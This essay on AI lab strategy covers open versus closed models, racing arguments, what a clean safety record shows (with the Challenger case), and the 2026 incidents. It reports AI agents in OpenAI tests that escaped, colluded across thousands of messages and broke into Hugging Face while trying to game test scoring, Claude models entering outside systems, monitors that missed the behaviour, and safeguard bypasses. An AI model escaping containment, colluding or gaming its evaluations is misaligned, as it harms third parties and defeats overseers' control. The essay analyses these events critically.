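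Failed open releases are easier to find than failed closed ones, because the weights usually stay online after people lose interest. A researcher could randomly sample them and investigate what each developer had wanted to achieve. The sample would still miss models like Behemoth, which its developer decided not to release after all.

### OpenAI's plan to become less open

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. On 2 January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and the other founders about an essay that warned against developing AI openly. He took seriously its argument that publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware if AI suddenly began to improve very fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI.

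Sutskever told Musk in an email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange in its public reply to Musk's lawsuit, to show that Musk had never expected the company to give everything away. The quotation left out Sutskever's next remark, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, for recruitment.

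In 2016 OpenAI's openness was partly a way to hire people, and its founders already expected to end it. OpenAI made that expectation public in April 2018, when its charter said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing. Anyone who joined or donated before then because of the openness had reason to feel misled, even if closing was the right decision.

Whether OpenAI was right to keep its methods secret depends on several things we can partly check, including whether secrecy held back reckless developers. OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 without explaining how it had trained it, and DeepSeek published a comparable model, with its method, four months later. Secrecy didn't keep the technique from others for long, but we should compare those four months with the time rivals would have needed if OpenAI had published. If they would have needed only one month,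 secrecy delayed them by three. That delay benefited the public if OpenAI used it to make its models safer, but hardly at all if OpenAI used it only to win customers.

Another question is whether everyone has benefited from the results, as promised. OpenAI points to the hundreds of millions of people who use the free version of ChatGPT. They do benefit, but the promise was so vague that almost any popular product would fulfil it. The sudden leap that Sutskever feared hasn't happened in the form he described, so his main reason for becoming less open remains untested.

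Sutskever made one forecast that we can score. In March 2023, after OpenAI had withheld nearly all technical details of GPT-4, he told The Verge that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Not everyone thinks so yet. In January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on this question, and in August the company released an open-weight model. But the forecast was about what people would believe, so its failure wouldn't show that open-sourcing AI is wise.

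### How far behind open models are

If open models were years behind closed ones, releasing them would do less good and less harm. The UK's AI Security Institute measures the gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It finds the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and compares their release dates.

The Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as a closed Claude model from four months earlier. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a Claude model nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so either model might do worse against a real company.

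Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of general ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its results for particular skills.

| What the researchers measured | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
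| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Assembling furniture from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 months |

Since 2025, the general gap seems to have widened a little and the hacking gap to have narrowed, but the estimates are too rough to show a firm trend. They also describe only the best open model at each date, whoever made it. A typical open developer is much further behind, so a company deciding whether to release its next model can't assume that it will nearly catch up.

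Measuring the gap in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. We can't tell from AISI's results whether open models will match those jumps as quickly.

A hospital that wants to run an excellent model on its own computers would like no gap between open and closed models, but the people who defend its network need time to prepare. Lawfare warns that open models have caught up enough to be extremely useful for several kinds of hacking, but a gap of four to seven months still gives defenders with access to the best closed models a chance to find and fix weaknesses first.

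### Benefits and harms to other people

AISI lists several benefits of open models. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their work, and no developer can change or withdraw a model they rely on. Researchers can examine the parameters directly, which some kinds of safety research require. Open models can also be very cheap. The simulated attack cost about $85 to run with either of the Claude models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

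Attackers benefit from the same low prices. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the attacks' low cost largely to freely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to other companies' models. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

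To blame open releases for this rise, we would need to know what the attackers would have done without them. Some would have bought stolen access to closed models, as other attackers already do. Others would have been deterred by the price or the risk of the developer noticing and cutting them off. The NCSC gives no breakdown, so its report shows that open models contributed but not how much. This evidence is also very recent. As late as September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes.

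The reassurance about familiar weaknesses may not last either. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, who therefore couldn't yet protect themselves by updating.

Open image models have caused a different kind of harm. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding almost 3,000 illegal AI-made images of child sexual abuse on one dark-web forum in a month. Offenders there discussed making them on their own computers with open models, chiefly Stable Diffusion. The affected children and families had no say in Stability's bet, and the company's download figures included the offenders as users.

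Critics want developers to hold back dangerous abilities. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, refused none of its requests for help with hacking or with biology that could be misused, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Closed models also have weaknesses, and another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two of them. But a closed lab can repair its safeguards, whereas anyone with a copy of an open model can remove that model's safeguards.

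Supporters of open release can also point to a success. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, because closed models restrict work on cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, since a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He seems right about hospitals, at least for now. The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can harm defenders, though a lab could also address this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted closed model.

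People on both sides have money at stake. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Anthropic, which has named safety as its main worry about them, sells a competing product. These interests are a reason to check their evidence carefully rather than dismiss it.

### Why the record is lopsided

Much of the good that open models do leaves no public trace. A company that runs one privately doesn't report to the developer, and a lower software bill or a failed attack doesn't make the news. A successful attack is more likely to become public, but the model used in it usually isn't publicly identified. Sophos (2026), a security company, says it is still difficult to prove that an attack used AI. It could prove this in one case only because the attacker had left the development tools on a device that its investigators could examine.

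Misuse of closed models is easier to detect because the developer can monitor its own service. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that Anthropic's misuse reports cover only Anthropic's models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being seen. Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and open models in 200. The closed labs notice 40 of the 100, and investigators identify the model in 5% of the remaining attacks of each kind. The public record would contain 43 attacks with closed models and 10 with open ones. Closed models would appear to be used more than four times as often as open ones, even though attackers used them half as often.

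Open models look safer than they are when misuse goes unreported. They also look less useful than they are, because ordinary use goes unreported too, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Researchers could reduce both errors by surveying randomly chosen organisations about which models they run, what they gain from them and what attacks they have suffered, though they would still have to record many of the attackers' models as unknown.

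## Racing and the disaster that has not happened

Surveys could reveal some of the hidden uses of open models, but they can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Fear of such a catastrophe has still shaped some of the largest strategic bets in AI. On 25 May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that since it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman proposed a lab that would create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

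Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, reasoned similarly. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy AI they can't trust, and argues that a lab that puts safety first needs to work with the most advanced models. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in a passage that Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted in December 2025. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others.

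### The case for racing

The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful than the rivals who would otherwise lead.
4. Our joining won't add enough speed or danger to cancel that gain.

Hardly anyone disputes that a single lab can't prevent advanced AI by staying out. But Altman asked about humanity, and what humanity does depends on all the labs and governments together. If every lab races because it is sure the others will, that certainty helps cause the race. The claim that AI will be built "anyway" also doesn't specify when. OpenAI committed to scaling well before its rivals did, so it may have hastened the development that Altman considered unstoppable.

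Altman's view has some historical support. Bengio (2026) recalls in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control in 1946, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Governments later agreed to limit nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons, but only after several countries had the bomb. Altman now sounds less certain. According to Bengio, he told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "we have a choice in front of us".

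Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks engineers could build the tools to control the pace of AI. He thinks they lack political will and also legal protection, since companies that agreed to hold back together might break competition law. If he is right, the claim that somebody will build advanced AI anyway is true when one lab holds back alone, but only until governments change the rules.

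How much it matters who builds AI first depends on how hard AI is to control. If nobody can control it, the winner's good intentions won't help. Bengio takes roughly this view, writing that no company and neither the United States nor China is prepared to build it safely. If control is easy, the winner's skill at safety matters less, though its plans for using its power may matter a great deal. Being first with good safety methods helps most when control is difficult but possible. Anthropic's essay divides the possibilities in a similar way. The company expects to contribute most in the intermediate cases, and says that in the worst ones its job would be to warn others and perhaps to help halt AI progress.

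The winner also needs a lead that lasts long enough to use. The best open models are only months behind the closed ones, so a careful winner would have little time for extra safety work before others caught up. A few months could still be enough to test a model properly or warn a government.

Every lab can say that it would be more careful than its rivals, but at most one can be right. OpenAI's founders soon doubted each other. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted could let him become a dictator. In the same email they told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

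Promises about future conduct are also hard to rely on. In 2015 Altman told Musk that their lab would "aggressively support all regulation". In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) quotes Alex Bores, the sponsor of a New York AI safety law, as saying that OpenAI and others successfully lobbied to weaken it. Bores was defending his own bill, but his account is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise. In notes titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, the software designer Andy Matuschak complains more generally that Anthropic's essay doesn't discuss the enormous incentives that founders, funders and employees will have to speed up, or explain why they would resist them.

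A lab can best answer such doubts by giving up something valuable. In 2022 Anthropic kept its first Claude for safety research, which left the market open for ChatGPT. That is real evidence of restraint, though Anthropic had much less to lose then. Mowshowitz thinks its 2026 prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. OpenAI has shown some restraint too. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company paused some work on models in August and delayed a release while it reconsidered its safety practices.

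Anthropic also has an argument that doesn't depend on winning. It expects some of the most serious problems to appear only in models close to human ability, and some safety methods to work only on large models, so researchers who use only small models can't study either. This is a good reason for researchers to have access to the best models but a weaker reason to build them, since labs could give outsiders access. In 2023, however, no lab was obliged to do that, and Anthropic couldn't count on it.

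The effect on the race itself is the easiest part of the argument to neglect. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20% if an existing lab wins and 10% if we do. If we join, we win one time in four, so the average risk becomes

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

If we join and nothing else changes, we therefore lower the risk of disaster by 2.5 percentage points. But if our joining also makes everyone hurry, and this adds three points to the risk whoever wins, we raise the risk overall, even though we are twice as careful as anyone else.

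Suppose four new labs each make this calculation. Each expects to add two percentage points of risk by speeding up development, but believes it will lower the risk by half a point overall. If none of them is more careful than the lab they were worried about, the risk rises from 20% to 28%.

In a 2023 essay, Anthropic accepted that safety research could speed up dangerous technology, and said it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable. But as Matuschak points out, the essay doesn't discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. Supporters can answer that one more lab makes little difference in a crowded race. That is probably true of a lab founded today, which would also have less chance of winning, but it is less true of OpenAI in 2015 or of Anthropic once it had taken the lead.

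### Bengio's call to leave

In a letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He wrote that the companies' safety work wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claims that the United States must beat China and that each American company must beat the others. Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he had complained that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful.

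He wasn't condemning those who stay, and he granted that they have far more information and resources than the public. He also admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. His admission gives today's employees good reason to check whether they are doing the same, though it doesn't prove that they are.

The obvious reply is that if careful people leave, less careful people will replace them, which is the argument for racing applied to one person's job. Benton says many of his former colleagues feel caught between that outcome and taking part in enormous harm. The reply is strongest for someone whose work a lab can't easily replace and whose advice it follows, and weak for someone whose main effect is to reassure customers and regulators. If a large group left together, rather than one person, the lab would have to explain itself and might have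 to delay a model.

People who leave can also keep working on the problem. Benton went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bengio was partly recruiting for LawZero, his own nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He clearly had an interest in the outcome, but he also offered people somewhere to go.

### What a clean record can show

People who think the labs are being careful enough can point out that nothing like the disaster Bengio fears has happened. We can calculate how much reassurance this should give us. If every trial carries the same risk, p, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

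(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the risk per trial |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true risk may be far below the bound, or even zero. But 30 uneventful releases can't show that it is below 1%, and a 1% chance of a very large disaster would be alarming. The bound also assumes that we notice every disaster. That is reasonable for the largest ones, but if we notice only half of the accidents of some smaller kind, the bound for that kind after 30 releases rises to 19%.

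Successive AI models aren't similar trials either. Each new generation can do things the last one couldn't, and developers let it act for longer with less supervision. A clean record from weaker models is therefore weak evidence that stronger ones are safe, much as 30 safe crossings by car are weak evidence that a bridge will hold a heavy lorry. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. Safety methods also improve, so the next model could be less dangerous than the last. We can't tell from the record whether those improvements will matter more than the added capability and autonomy.

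A clean record is some evidence that the risk is low. If we began by thinking that the risk of disaster per release was equally likely to be 1% or 10%, ten releases without a disaster would raise the probability that it was 1% to 72%. But the two sides mainly disagree about whether the risk will stay tiny or become large once models reach a certain level of ability, and we couldn't tell which from those ten releases.

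### The flights without damage

NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a shuttle when Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that some managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Twenty-four successes rule out only risks above about 12%, so the record was compatible with both estimates. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, or 1.5%.

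Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold might stop the seals from working. When NASA and company managers discussed whether temperature had affected the O-rings before, they compared only the seven earlier flights whose boosters had come back with damage. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F (12 to 24°C), with no obvious pattern. The managers left out the 16 flights that had come back undamaged.

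| Temperature at launch | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 35/8,855, or 0.4%. Wald had to estimate failures he couldn't see, but here the failures were visible and the successes needed for comparison were missing from the discussion.

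Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the full record to estimate the risk that this joint would fail disastrously. They put it at about 13% at 31°F (−1°C), roughly the temperature forecast for the launch, and about 2% at 60°F. They made these estimates knowing the outcome, and the 13% figure is a long extrapolation because no shuttle had flown below 53°F. But the data in the table existed before the launch, though the engineers had only an evening to collect it.

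### How people learn from near misses

Each damaged O-ring before Challenger was a near miss. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that people at NASA gradually came to regard the damage as normal because the shuttles kept returning safely. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, including NASA staff and students, read about a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third a fault appeared but the spacecraft survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and lower after the failure. This resembles outcome bias, but participants also treated the near miss as a success even though it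 had revealed the fault.

In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on through a possible storm. Those who knew that the rover had already come through storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk. They seem to have felt safer, although all participants had the same figures for the chance of damage.

Near misses don't always have this effect. In later research on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became less inclined to protect themselves if an earlier storm looked like a disaster that hadn't happened, and more inclined if it looked like one that had nearly happened. The way someone describes a near miss can therefore affect whether it makes people more or less careful.

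March, Sproull and Tamuz explain in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991) why such disagreements are hard to settle. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. Organisations that face rare disasters can't wait for a large sample, so the researchers suggest learning more from each event by recording it in detail, having people with different views interpret it, and working out what else could easily have happened. Aviation does some of this through confidential reports of near misses. But people can read their existing beliefs into a single detailed story, so the tests for counterfactual claims apply here too.

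### Disasters that leave no observers

There is a stranger reason to distrust a clean record. If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to write it down, so people who look back always find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a paper of that title. (The word refers to human observers, not to the company.) Suppose a catastrophe had a probability P of happening, and humanity had a probability Q of surviving it. Of the possible histories that still contain people, the share in which it happened is

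PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is 9%. Someone who relied on the surviving record would therefore think the catastrophe much less likely than it was, which would be survivorship bias in which the observers are the survivors.

Teruji Thomas (2024) argues against this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denying that unobservable catastrophes create a bias like ordinary survivorship bias. A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie helps explain why survival might still be evidence. A prisoner faces 50 marksmen, and they all miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably conclude that they probably meant to miss.

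The disagreement is over whether our own survival counts as evidence of how high the risk was. Suppose we thought it equally likely that the last century carried a 1% or a 50% risk of killing everyone. If survival counts, the probability that the risk was 1% rises from 50% to 66%. If we treat survival as something we were bound to observe, the probability stays at 50%. The example of the marksmen makes counting survival seem more natural, but philosophers haven't settled the question.

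For AI, the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence makes little practical difference, because capable AI agents have existed for only a few years. Even if survival counts, three years without extinction are only 6% more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 10,000 than if it is 2%. The anthropic shadow also covers only disasters that leave few or no witnesses. People would notice if an AI system blacked out a country, so the absence of such accidents is ordinary evidence and offers some reassurance.

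### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scoring.

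Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and Anthropic later found a fourth case. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had given Claude internet access on purpose.

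The immediate damage was limited, and Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. These incidents were near misses only compared with a catastrophe, though. Hugging Face suffered an actual break-in and went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

Whether the incidents show that labs catch problems depends on who noticed and what stopped the agents.

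| Event | Who noticed | What ended it or limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs at OpenAI, May and June | An internal team, then a monitoring tool | On-call staff let the June tests continue |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI's staff were unaware for several days | Activity faded after many agents' runs ended, for reasons METR doesn't know |
| Claude's four incidents, from January | Anthropic, by searching old records in July and August | The models kept to their assigned exercises, and one stopped when it recognised that its target was real |

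Sabin describes the early signs at OpenAI and quotes the company's admission that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight bias might make those signs look clearer than they were. But staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission weeks before the attack, and a tool had raised an alarm, so investigating further would not have taken much foresight. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the delay in noticing the break-in.

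Anthropic's one reassuring case, in which a model stopped its attack, is weaker than it looks, because the model usually carried on when researchers reran it from various points in the record. Anthropic concluded that the model's stopping "may have been a lucky outcome". It also says it had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its pre-release checks. Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team, thinks luck partly explains why the company hasn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

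The number of incidents can also give a false impression of how the models behave. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and the three incidents it found came from six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated similar situations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The count was low mostly because the dangerous circumstances rarely occurred together. Anthropic is cautious about the simulated figures because the models always said, correctly this time, that they thought the situation was simulated.

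METR's study has the same gap as the discussion before Challenger. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, but METR analyzed only those that used the message board. Learning why those agents joined in would require comparing them with agents that had equally impossible tasks and did nothing wrong. A fuller comparison was hardly possible, because METR's three investigators had only six days on site and had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

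Both companies' first accounts were also milder than their later ones. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a similar change, from treating the break-in mainly as a security problem to blaming the models' own strategies. Outsiders should therefore be slow to accept a first report that a near miss was only a technical error. An outsider counting known break-ins of this kind in June would probably have found none, although Claude's first had happened in January.

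The main reasons for reassurance come from what the labs did next. Anthropic widened its search to 481 million records and found no other case as serious, and its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. This evidence is useful for judging future tests, but neither company had the relevant safeguards running when the incidents happened. Another of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the situation as simulated based on the model's stated reasoning.

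The incidents are much better evidence of danger than of safety. Safeguards didn't stop the worst one, and the harm stayed small largely because the agents were pursuing test scores rather than something worse. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". The incidents show that a clean record up to June would have been a poor reason to rule out a catastrophe, though they don't show that one is likely.

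A warning is useful only if people learn of it. Booth reports that the new laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal this one. An OpenAI employee told him that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". Benton wants stricter reporting of near misses. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations that also examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. This resembles what March and his colleagues recommended for organisations with few disasters to learn from.

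### Who gains and who bears the risk

OpenAI ran its tests to learn about its own models, but some of the harm fell on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since contacted dozens of outside parties about unwanted activity by its models. In DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), Justin Brown draws the same contrast on a larger scale, writing that investors can buy a share of the gains from Anthropic's bet while nobody can pay to avoid the risk.

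This difference can make racing profitable for a lab but a net loss for the world as a whole. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion would gain $200 billion by racing, but racing adds a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and costs other people $50 trillion, which is less than half a year of the world's economic output.

- The lab's average result is 0.99 × $200 billion − 0.01 × $500 billion, a gain of $193 billion.
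- Everyone else's average result is 0.01 × $50 trillion, a loss of $500 billion.

The lab can act rationally and still leave the world $307 billion worse off on average. Its owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their calculation would be the same if the disaster cost others ten times as much.

Other people may also benefit from racing, for example by getting new medicines sooner. If those benefits came to more than $307 billion, the total would be positive. If the lab is more careful than its rivals, its racing could also reduce the danger to everyone. But these are claims about other people's interests, and a lab that profits from racing shouldn't be the only one to assess them.

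The usual ways of making a company pay for the risks it creates may not work for AI labs. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers normally charge more for dangerous activities, which gives companies a reason to make them safer. If nobody can insure the largest losses, no premium will reflect them, and a lab's accounts could look the same whether the risk it imposes on others is one in a hundred or one in a million.
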